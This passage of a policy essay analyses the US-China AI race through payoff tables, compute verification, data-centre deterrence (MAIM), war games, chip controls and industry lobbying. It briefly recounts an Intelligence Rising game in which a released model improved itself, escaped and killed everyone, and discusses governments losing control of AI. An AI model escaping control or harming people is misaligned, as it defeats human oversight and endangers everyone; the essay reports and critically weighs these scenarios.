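| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real p. A 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found that 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but AI can seek power without getting it. The result also depends on how bad losing is. In the example, living under a dominant rival is worth 1, which is better than catastrophe. If living under a rival were worth 0, Washington would need about 67% confidence rather than 50% when p is 40%.

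Leaders also act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. A president who puts p near zero, as Trump seems to, is still in the prisoner's dilemma. If Washington put p at 5% and Beijing put it at 40%, Washington would race even if it fully trusted China to hold back, because its expected payoff would be 3.8 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Beijing would expect this and race as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind. In this game, a risk between 10% and 25% is frightening but too small to make restraint stable without some outside check.

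The published papers use numbers that favour restraint more. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, so a country should hold back even if it sees just a one in nine chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, 5 and 3, require a one in three chance, though they warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs. Their reasoning is odd because their long discussion of danger lowers the payoff when both countries race, which doesn't end the prisoner's dilemma. It ends because of their doubts about a decisive advantage and their hopes for cooperation. If racing is dangerous, it should also be dangerous for a country that races alone, and including that risk would have made their case stronger.

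### Could either country check?

Verification can make restraint stable even when the danger is modest. Suppose that if one country secretly starts to race, inspectors have a probability d of catching it early enough for the other to join in without falling behind. The cheating country gets 2(1 − p) if caught in time and 4(1 − p) if not. When p is 10%, restraint becomes stable once d reaches one in three. Advocates of racing who dismiss any agreement because cheating is possible are therefore asking for more certainty than they need. But late detection may be worthless, because by then the cheating country could have an unbeatable lead.

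Katzke and Futerman say countries still rarely agree to inspections because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a rival is keeping its promise may also see secrets that would help in a war. This problem is smallest for technologies whose military uses look different from civilian ones and that aren't yet part of the ordinary economy. They think superintelligence meets both conditions, because it would need exceptionally large data centres, which satellites can spot, and nobody uses it yet. Whistle-blowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks.

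The idea that large data centres would reveal a superintelligence project was easier to believe in December 2024 than it is now, because commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra now need enormous data centres too. An inspector who found one in China couldn't tell from the outside whether its owner was training a superintelligence, training an office assistant or answering customers' questions. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting buildings.

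More efficient training would make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which satellites could not detect. So the critics' proposal is most practical as a delay of some years, and it becomes less reliable the longer it lasts.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on fear instead of trust, through a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this system, no country would try to build a superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb it.

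Jacob Stokes, who studies China at CNAS, has called on the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. Such a plan restrains only China unless Washington accepts that China may threaten American data centres in the same way, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to restrain every country, including the United States.

The argument for such threats is that they don't require either side to trust the other and could gain time for safety research and diplomacy. If a rival were about to get an unbreakable advantage and nothing else could stop it, a limited attack might look like the least bad choice.

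Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways in which deterrence of this kind could fail:

- **Progress outside the target.** An attack on a data centre doesn't destroy better algorithms or chip designs, so it delays superintelligence rather than preventing it.
- **Better defences.** As projects become harder to sabotage or hack, the only remaining threat is a missile.
- **Mistakes.** A government could bomb a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous training run was happening there.
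- **Different beliefs.** If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they won't understand which project would provoke an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence would still be better than a race, because a race could lead to nuclear war too.

Threats of attack also make verification harder. If China gave inspectors a list of its data centres, the list would be just as useful to people planning strikes. A country that feared an attack would have good reason to bury, scatter or hide its computers, and its rival would then find it harder to tell whether it was holding back on AI development.

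The United States and China might never carry out such threats. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, but it could photograph those missiles. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

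Taiwan is a more likely place for a war to start, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. Export controls are the most effective way for the United States to slow China's AI, but they may also weaken one of China's reasons not to attack. If Chinese companies can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, China loses less if a war destroys the factories, and the United States may lose more than China does. The controls won't necessarily lead to an invasion, which would still do China enormous harm in other ways.

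### What happened in the exercises

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise put people in the position of having to decide. According to RAND's description of the format, players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Predd and colleagues report on six runs, each with two turns:

1. American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months.
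2. A leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

Players in both turns had to judge technical claims they couldn't easily check. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a system was really AGI and what lasting advantage it would bring. Many recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to secret government data. Rich Girven, who wrote about the exercise for the same project, noticed that even experienced policymakers struggled with so much technical and political uncertainty at once.

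The players' recommendations depended largely on which danger they took more seriously. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. This fits the game above, in which people with the same information make opposite choices if they disagree about p.

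In a Paris exercise reported by TIME, twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race between countries and companies. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. At a crucial stage, none of the teams spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

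This ending is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because the designers built their view that advanced AI is near and dangerous into the rules. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with a strong sense of how fast things could go wrong. The players' distrust is better evidence, since they chose to race even after he warned them that it would end in disaster. But losing a game doesn't endanger players' families, so they may take risks that real leaders wouldn't.

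Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game as evidence that countries that fall behind will attack. The study they cite, led by Gruetzemacher, was about Intelligence Rising, the same game used in the Paris session. Since both results come from the same set of rules, they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

"Two Moonshots" has a different limitation, which is that all the players were on the American side and were told that China had begun a crash programme with a deadline. The exercise could show how Americans might react to such news, but not whether China would start a programme or how it would respond to an American one. RAND has run hundreds of games about AGI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. More games can reveal gaps in a government's plans, such as the lack of anyone who can check a company's claim, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of war or catastrophe,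 because the designers have to choose that probability or leave it out.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

The best reply to the critics is that a country far ahead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to do extra safety work. With a seven-month lead, it could spend three months making its AI safe and still be four months ahead. With no lead, it would have to skip that work or lose the race. Sullivan made a similar argument to TIME in February 2025. He saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win, because the purpose of winning was to have AI that works for Americans.

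Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires China to accept an American lead without attacking, and Washington to then use that lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The calculation also leaves out competition between American companies. If OpenAI paused for three months of the country's seven-month lead over China, Anthropic or Google might pass it, so no company could safely use that lead on its own. The government would have to make all the leading American companies pause together, but in the United States even testing AI models is still voluntary. Three months also might not be enough, because researchers don't know how hard it is to control a superintelligence.

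Still, a country can gain a lead either by working faster and taking more risks or by slowing its rival with export controls and better security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include both in their definition of racing, but their main argument, that haste makes AI more dangerous, applies only to the first. A government could protect its lead, require careful testing and accept a later date for AGI. Export controls would still carry some risk over Taiwan, and they could persuade Beijing that it has to race.

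Critics of restraint are also right that a country that holds back alone may lose. In the game, it gets the worst payoff short of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid saying what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since each country's choices affect the other's. That is a fair answer while China appears not to be racing, but it would be much less helpful if the Chinese government took chips from several companies for a single AGI project.

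### Talking while competing

In September 2026, the month Xi was due in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The competition continued, and in November the US government acted against the remote use of Nvidia chips and the theft of American AI.

The agreement is evidence that rivals can talk while they are still competing. It fits Bessent's claim that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, but it also fits growing Chinese concern about loss of control. It is only weak evidence that either country would hold back, because governments give up almost nothing by agreeing to talk, and one that intended to race would have good reason to agree. Letting foreigners check what a large data centre was doing would be much stronger evidence, because a country with a secret project would find that hard to accept.

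The two countries could cooperate on some things without much trust. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Similarly, each country would benefit if the other learned to control its AI.

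In the game, if shared safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, a race would become less deadly, but restraint would no longer be stable without inspections, because a country would again do better by racing alone than by holding back. Talks about safety techniques would therefore work best alongside talks about verification.

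## Does aiming at AGI pull effort away from using AI well?

A race for AGI could be costly even without a war or a disaster, if it led the government to neglect the AI it already has. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, made the best-known case for this in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, they argue roughly as follows:

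1. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so a policy of reaching it first has no clear finish line.
2. AI will probably keep improving step by step, as other general-purpose technologies did, and superintelligence is unlikely to be close.
3. Most of the gains from an invention come from using it widely. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because it was better at production.
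4. Washington should therefore put the use of AI first. Otherwise the United States could have the best models in the world and still fall behind countries that make better use of theirs.

Most of what they ask for is dull administrative work. They want the government to teach its employees to use AI and warn them about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too much. They also want it to update its computers, open up data that agencies keep separate, and spend billions of dollars on AI over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. University researchers would get public computing power.

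Horowitz and Kahn hope that success in government would encourage companies too. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. Often the tool doesn't suit the problem, or nobody can connect it to the systems a company already uses.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is milder than their title. They object only to pursuing AGI "at the expense of near-term adoption". They don't ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they support spending on research, chips and power that would bring more advanced AI sooner.

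### What has aged since GPT-5

Horowitz and Kahn, writing just after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, saw the model as a normal advance. They thought the best models still had the same weaknesses as in 2022: shallow reasoning, trouble with unfamiliar situations, a tendency to make things up, and no long-term memory or way to keep learning.

Some of that is out of date. GPT-6 Astra handles the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fairly well and can find new ways into well-protected computer systems, so "shallow" is no longer a fair description. The point about memory has held up better, since Astra came close to a perfect score on those games only with outside software that preserved its reasoning. Its weak result on long workflows also suggests that it still makes too many mistakes to do a big job unsupervised.

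The writer Jan Krikke repeated much the same list of weaknesses in Asia Times in 2026 and called the gap between AI and human intelligence "structural". A strategy based on such a list needs to be rechecked whenever a new model comes out.

Horowitz and Kahn's case for adoption relies on slow progress, because they say that the competition will probably last a generation. If a company instead built AI in 2028 that could write the software to connect itself to an agency's records and teach the staff to use it, a long training course on the chatbots of 2026 would be mostly wasted. A country with the best model might then catch up in adoption quickly.

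Other parts of the programme would help however fast AI improves. No AI can analyse maintenance records that an agency keeps on paper, or run on a classified network without approval. Slow purchasing does more harm if AI improves quickly.

The armed forces are the best example. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its secure networks, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 critique for the Asia Society by Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades. Graylin also mentions reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for operations against Iran when it was 20 months old. If AI capability doubles every four months, a model that is 12 months behind is one-eighth as capable as the best available, and one that is 20 months behind is one thirty-second as capable.

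A delay like that can cancel out a national lead. If Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months and China's army took three months to put a new model to use, its AI would be ten months behind the American frontier. American forces, at 12 months behind, would be using slightly less advanced AI than China's army despite American companies' seven-month lead.

The three-month figure is my own guess, because Graylin says only that Chinese agencies have far fewer delays. He also points out that Chinese officials review models before their public release. But much of that review tests whether a model will refuse political questions, and a model that passes may still be useless for planning an air strike.

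### Who is ahead in using AI?

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. Its factories installed 354,000 of them in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which relays figures from the International Federation of Robotics. American factories installed nearly 38,500, less than a ninth as many, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), which uses the same data. China's share of robot installations is about twice its share of world manufacturing, which is nearly 30%.

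Industrial robots don't necessarily use AI, though. The term covers any reprogrammable machine for jobs such as welding or lifting, and many repeat one movement all day. The federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago, well before AGI became a common topic in Washington. So American interest in AGI can't have caused the gap, although it may have kept officials from addressing it.

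For AI itself, the answer depends on the survey. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys. A 2025 Economist article, which Mint republished as *China, America are racing to develop the best AI*, cites another by IBM.

| Who counted, and when | What they counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
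| IBM, 2024 | Companies using AI | 50% | About 33% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among people surveyed in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The way a survey groups its answers can change which region appears to lead in AI use. In McKinsey's survey, about the same share of respondents regularly used AI for work in Greater China (56%) as in North America (57%). These totals combine people who used it only for work (25% in Greater China and 15% in North America) with people who used it both for work and for themselves (31% and 42%). Counting only the first group gives Greater China a 10-point lead.

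The counts of Chinese users are even further apart. CSIS calculates that Microsoft's rate equals about 150 million people. A month later, a Chinese government body counted more than 600 million users of generative AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026). The two must define a user very differently. China's official target is also unclear. According to a Foreign Policy article summarised in 2026 by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, nobody outside the government seems sure what a 70% penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices would measure.

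User counts also don't measure whether people do anything useful with AI. By one estimate in the Economist article, the Chinese state accounted for roughly half of the demand for DeepSeek's model, and local governments used AI to organise hospital records, answer citizens' questions and find missing people. A late-2026 Foreign Affairs article, also summarised by Minval Politika, reports that many of these projects were shallow. Offices often ran DeepSeek on stand-alone machines instead of building it into their software. Small hospitals lacked systems to collect the data it needed, and some still kept patients' records on paper.

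That article argues that the United States actually leads in adoption. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and America's business software market is about ten times the size of China's. About 95% of American doctors use electronic records. These figures measure readiness for AI more than use of it, but Horowitz and Kahn want this kind of groundwork, and America has more of it than their comparison with China suggests.

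China may be improving faster. The Economist article reports that Jeffrey Ding, using data from 2020, ranked China 47th in the world at adopting technology, while newer data put it 32nd.

### Chinese models abroad

Graylin thinks its open models give China a significant advantage in diffusion. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 new models from them. In April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American companies use them too. Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

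An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, repeats Graylin's figures for Qwen and shares several sentences with his essay almost word for word, so the two aren't separate evidence.

The figures are real but easy to misread. One engineer can download a model dozens of times, and OpenRouter's data leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Free models also earn little. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit concerned about AI risk. When Airbnb uses Qwen to answer a customer, China has spread its technology and an American company has adopted AI, so both countries can count it as a success.

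### What the chip controls cost, and what they bought

The United States began its main chip controls in 2022, citing military reasons, but the usual argument for them today is that they protect the American lead in developing AGI. If the controls hurt chipmakers, they could also slow the spread of AI.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, says US export controls have done serious damage. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he says they have hurt American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, and firms in allied countries, including ASML in the Netherlands and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. He puts the cost at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and expects it to reduce research budgets for a decade. China has retaliated with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Western countries may have to build new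 supply chains for them.

Triolo doesn't say how he arrived at hundreds of billions. It matters a lot whether he means lost sales or falls in share prices, because Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, but nothing like that in sales. The loss also depends on whether there are other buyers. While American companies are short of chips, Nvidia can sell them most of what it would have sold to China. A maker of chipmaking machines has more trouble replacing Chinese customers, since few countries build chip factories on China's scale.

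Graylin and The Cipher Brief both say that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from a year or more to two or three months despite the controls. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six months, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at six to nine. A shrinking gap wouldn't prove that the controls failed to slow China down, because without them the gap might have closed completely.

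The evidence on computing power is more direct. The United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. These are Epoch AI's estimates, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. From 2022 to mid-2026, China got about 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power because its chips were weaker, as one would expect if the controls worked.

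They weren't the only cause, since American companies also spent far more and Beijing discouraged purchases. Graylin reports that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed the sales, and that Nvidia had apparently sold them none by the spring of 2026.

People on both sides of the argument agree that the shortage hurts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he has a reason to want the controls. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who has the opposite interest, had already complained about the shortage. Even Graylin, who wants much narrower controls, writes that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have had a "near-term effect" and that China's alternatives are still one or two generations behind. He thinks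 the restrictions have also made China build those alternatives sooner, which will leave Washington with less to bargain with later.

So the controls probably slowed Chinese training, at a cost nobody has measured well. They may also have slowed Chinese adoption. Companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them, and Triolo describes the H20, which Washington blocked for a few months in 2025, as mainly a chip for running models.

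### When only the best model will do

The strongest objection to putting adoption first is that some jobs need the best AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares the leading models to increasingly fast cars, and says the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to hardly anyone but racing drivers. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work".

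Wider adoption can't make up for a missing ability when a task is all-or-nothing. If a spy agency's model can't find the one flaw in a rival's network, the agency gets nothing, and a thousand copies of the model won't necessarily find it either. The loss is more gradual for a hospital, where a slightly worse model writes slightly worse letters.

Graylin answers that a lead of this kind doesn't last. Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed governments with its skill at breaking into computers, but he cites reports that unauthorized people soon had access to it, and tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed equally well. The tests show how fast another American company can catch up, not necessarily China. But 80,000 Hours expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months, so Graylin may be right about the order of magnitude of the lead.

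A few months is long enough for attackers to break into many networks, but also for operators to repair them if they're ready. A hospital or water company that doesn't use AI to look for flaws, or can't install the repairs, gets little protection from being in the country with the best model. So a country has to spread its AI widely to defend itself, even in the field where the frontier matters most.

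Graylin also compares the contest to a stag hunt, with the United States chasing the stag of superintelligence while China collects hares. Catching a stag takes two hunters working together, so the comparison assumes without proof that no country could build superintelligence alone, which advocates of racing dispute.

### Do the frontier and adoption compete for the same things?

Aiming at AGI does pull some effort away from using AI well, because both need chips, power and skilled people. A chip running an experiment can't be used to serve customers at the same time, and an engineer who joins OpenAI isn't available to fix the Pentagon's databases.

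But much of what companies build in pursuit of AGI also helps people use AI now. In his Foreign Affairs article, Colin Kahl says America's computing power lets its companies both train larger models and afford to answer customers' requests. Frontier capabilities also reach everyday tools quickly. Graylin mentions small Qwen models that run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. A country that concentrates on adoption still needs someone, at home or abroad, to do the frontier work.

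Wang sees talent working in a similar way: American companies earn more, so they can pay more, and researchers come from China partly because they will have more chips to work with. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there six years later. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), she argues that China's larger electricity supply can't make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory. If she's right, American frontier spending has brought in people and chips that will help with adoption later.

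### Was any money diverted?

The charge of diversion holds only if someone moved resources to AGI that would otherwise have gone into using AI. There's little sign of this in public spending. Congress never funded the Review Commission's proposed Manhattan Project, and no known federal programme pays a laboratory to build AGI. Transformer reported that the Pentagon's whole request for AI in 2024 was $1.8 billion. According to another Asia Times article, four American companies were on pace to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, some 360 times the Pentagon's request. Krikke writes that resources go to frontier models "sometimes at the expense of" adoption, but gives no example.

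Private money is harder to judge. In 2024, 3% of American venture capital for AI went into manufacturing, compared with 43% in China, according to the Economist article. American investors seem to prefer models and software to factories. But they also had a smaller manufacturing sector to invest in and far more money overall, so their 3% could still be a large sum. An investor who gave up on AGI would also be unlikely to buy record systems for rural clinics instead.

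Investors may still be making a mistake. Furman says the companies' valuations fit a market in which one company takes most of the business, as Google did in search, yet customers can switch from ChatGPT to Claude fairly easily. CSIS puts US economic growth in the first half of 2025 at only 0.1% excluding information-processing equipment and software, so a collapse in AI spending could also hurt people who never bought a share. That risk comes mostly from the companies' hopes of profit, though the government has encouraged the spending with fast permits, federal land and talk of winning.

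Attention is the main thing the government could have diverted. Officials can work on only a limited number of things at once, and a senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't use that time to ask why certification takes a year. Horowitz and Kahn make a persuasive case that Washington talks about AGI a great deal, but their claim that this talk has pushed adoption aside is less persuasive because, as they acknowledge, the administration's AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI. A commentary from CNAS (2025) welcomed the omission and called for evidence-based adoption strategies. The Pentagon has since made fast adoption its official priority, and its 2025 contracts with AI companies were for deploying existing models.

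The Pentagon's slow certification has simpler explanations than the pursuit of AGI, such as secret networks that need careful protection and purchasing rules that predate ChatGPT. Officials would have to deal with both whether or not the US pursued AGI. But a crash AGI programme could compete with other military work, because the DX rating that the Review Commission wanted for AI suppliers could put their orders ahead of most of the armed forces' own.

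## Who benefits from the race framing, and does it weaken regulation?

A company can profit from talk of a race even if the government never funds one. The company can cite China to argue for a contract, a power line or a vote against a bill. Critics think AI companies and their investors have done this for years, and that it has weakened regulation.

Their charge combines three claims that need different evidence: companies gain from the race framing, their use of it changed policy, and the framing is false. The first is easy to show but doesn't establish the other two. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". That is a judgement about China, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether American companies profited from the story.

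Transformer's article is one of the fullest accounts of the charge. The publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has close links with Anthropic, which competes with several companies the article criticises. The article also criticises Anthropic's chief executive, but the original documents are better sources where they exist.

### Selling the race

Technology companies used China as an argument before AGI was a common topic in Washington. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

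Sam Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials a year earlier did involve AGI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in a New Yorker article, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026), Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". When officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it, and the officials found no sign of such a project.

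Altman may have believed a rumour, so the story doesn't show that he made the project up. The pitch also failed, and OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

Altman had more success in January 2025, when he talked about AGI itself. In a 25-minute call days before the inauguration, he told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's presidency, according to three people cited by The Japan Times (2025). Altman was preparing to announce Stargate, which put OpenAI at the centre of the new president's AI agenda even though it was to be privately funded. The promise of AGI is useful to a company even without any mention of China. Merchant, who studied OpenAI's business for the AI Now Institute, describes it as a way to attract investment, sell to businesses and recruit staff.

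The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale supplied the Pentagon with AI services, so Wang had an obvious commercial interest, although the company's $249 million defence deal dates from 2022, more than two years before the advertisement. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, which warned officials not to accept a large risk of losing control of AI in order to stay ahead. He seems to have wanted both the contracts and some limits on the race.

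### One rival, five sets of requests

In March 2025 the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page submission from Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who brought up China in all five sets of proposals.

| Request | The argument about China | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | The laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones | Fewer rules and less liability |
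| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers probably have the same data already | Cheaper data and protection from lawsuits |
| Public finance and faster permits for data centres and power | Investors' money might otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Faster, cheaper construction |
| Quicker approval of AI for federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for government use | A very large customer |
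| Strict export controls on China, looser ones for friendly countries | American AI should spread faster than Chinese AI | Bigger markets with fewer Chinese competitors |

Lehane exaggerated most about copyright. He wrote that if American companies lost fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". But OpenAI already pays some publishers for their material. Without fair use, it would have less data and pay more for it, which would be a real disadvantage but wouldn't stop American companies from developing AI.

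He also put America's approach to AGI in the same sentence as a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A reader could easily conclude that China plans to have AGI by then, but the date matches China's 2017 plan, which set a goal for AI in general.

Other requests would help the country as well as OpenAI. Lehane complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and people who want the government to use more AI make the same complaint. He also asked for priority orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear, a much narrower request than the U.S.-China Commission's, which covered the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

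The Action Plan that followed in July contained several things OpenAI had wanted, including faster permits, quicker government purchasing and pressure on states not to regulate AI. Other companies had asked for similar things, so this doesn't prove OpenAI's influence. Abiri quotes Google's request that federal law override state laws on frontier models, and Anthropic's warning that developers might move abroad if they couldn't get enough energy. OpenAI also failed to win a request that mattered to it, which was to keep Biden's three groups of countries for chip exports, with changes. The administration dropped the whole framework in May.

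### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

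OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill, saying it supported federal regulation instead. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would help the United States keep its advantage over rivals such as China. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

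Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, credits Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, with a "winning crusade" against it. The investors certainly campaigned and certainly got what they wanted, but China was only one of many arguments against the bill. Fortune (2024) listed others that July:

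- The bill's language was vague.
- Developers feared liability for what customers did with their models.
- Small companies and open-source developers might suffer most.
- A few rich companies might end up with even more control over AI.

Besides investors and companies, the bill's opponents included House Science Committee Democrats, who urged the speaker of the California Assembly not to pass it in its current form, even after substantial amendments. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models rather than the riskiest uses. Lobbying may well have influenced him, but there is little evidence that the argument about China in particular changed his mind or that of someone he relied on.

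### Money for candidates

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, reported that the group had commitments of more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

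By the spring of 2026 Meta had launched two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for candidates in other state elections. It also funded the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China.

This spending could affect regulation even if the groups' candidates lose. A state legislator who sees groups with $100 million opposing people like Bores may sponsor a different kind of bill. But that effect would come from the money rather than the race framing, and the groups could produce it with advertisements about jobs or taxes.

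### What is a faster model worth?

The race framing may also weaken regulation by making it hard to discuss AI's downsides. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of solving it and the country should build more data centres.

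This reasoning is flawed because it puts no upper limit on the value of AGI. Even a tiny chance of getting AGI sooner would then outweigh any pollution, accident or lost job, and the same arithmetic would justify any other project that promised enough. The argument also works with an unlimited loss, such as permanent domination by China, so people who fear AGI can use it just as easily.

AI Now weakens its case by insisting that current AI is shallow, a view from 2025 that has held up poorly. But its objection doesn't depend on that view, because even if AGI were only a year away, a government would still have to choose between building it faster and building it more carefully.

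*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two law professors on the website Lawfare, argues that officials should weigh costs and benefits in decisions about AI, as they do for medicines, cars and power stations. It accepts that an American lead is worth having, but denies that it is worth pursuing regardless of the consequences.

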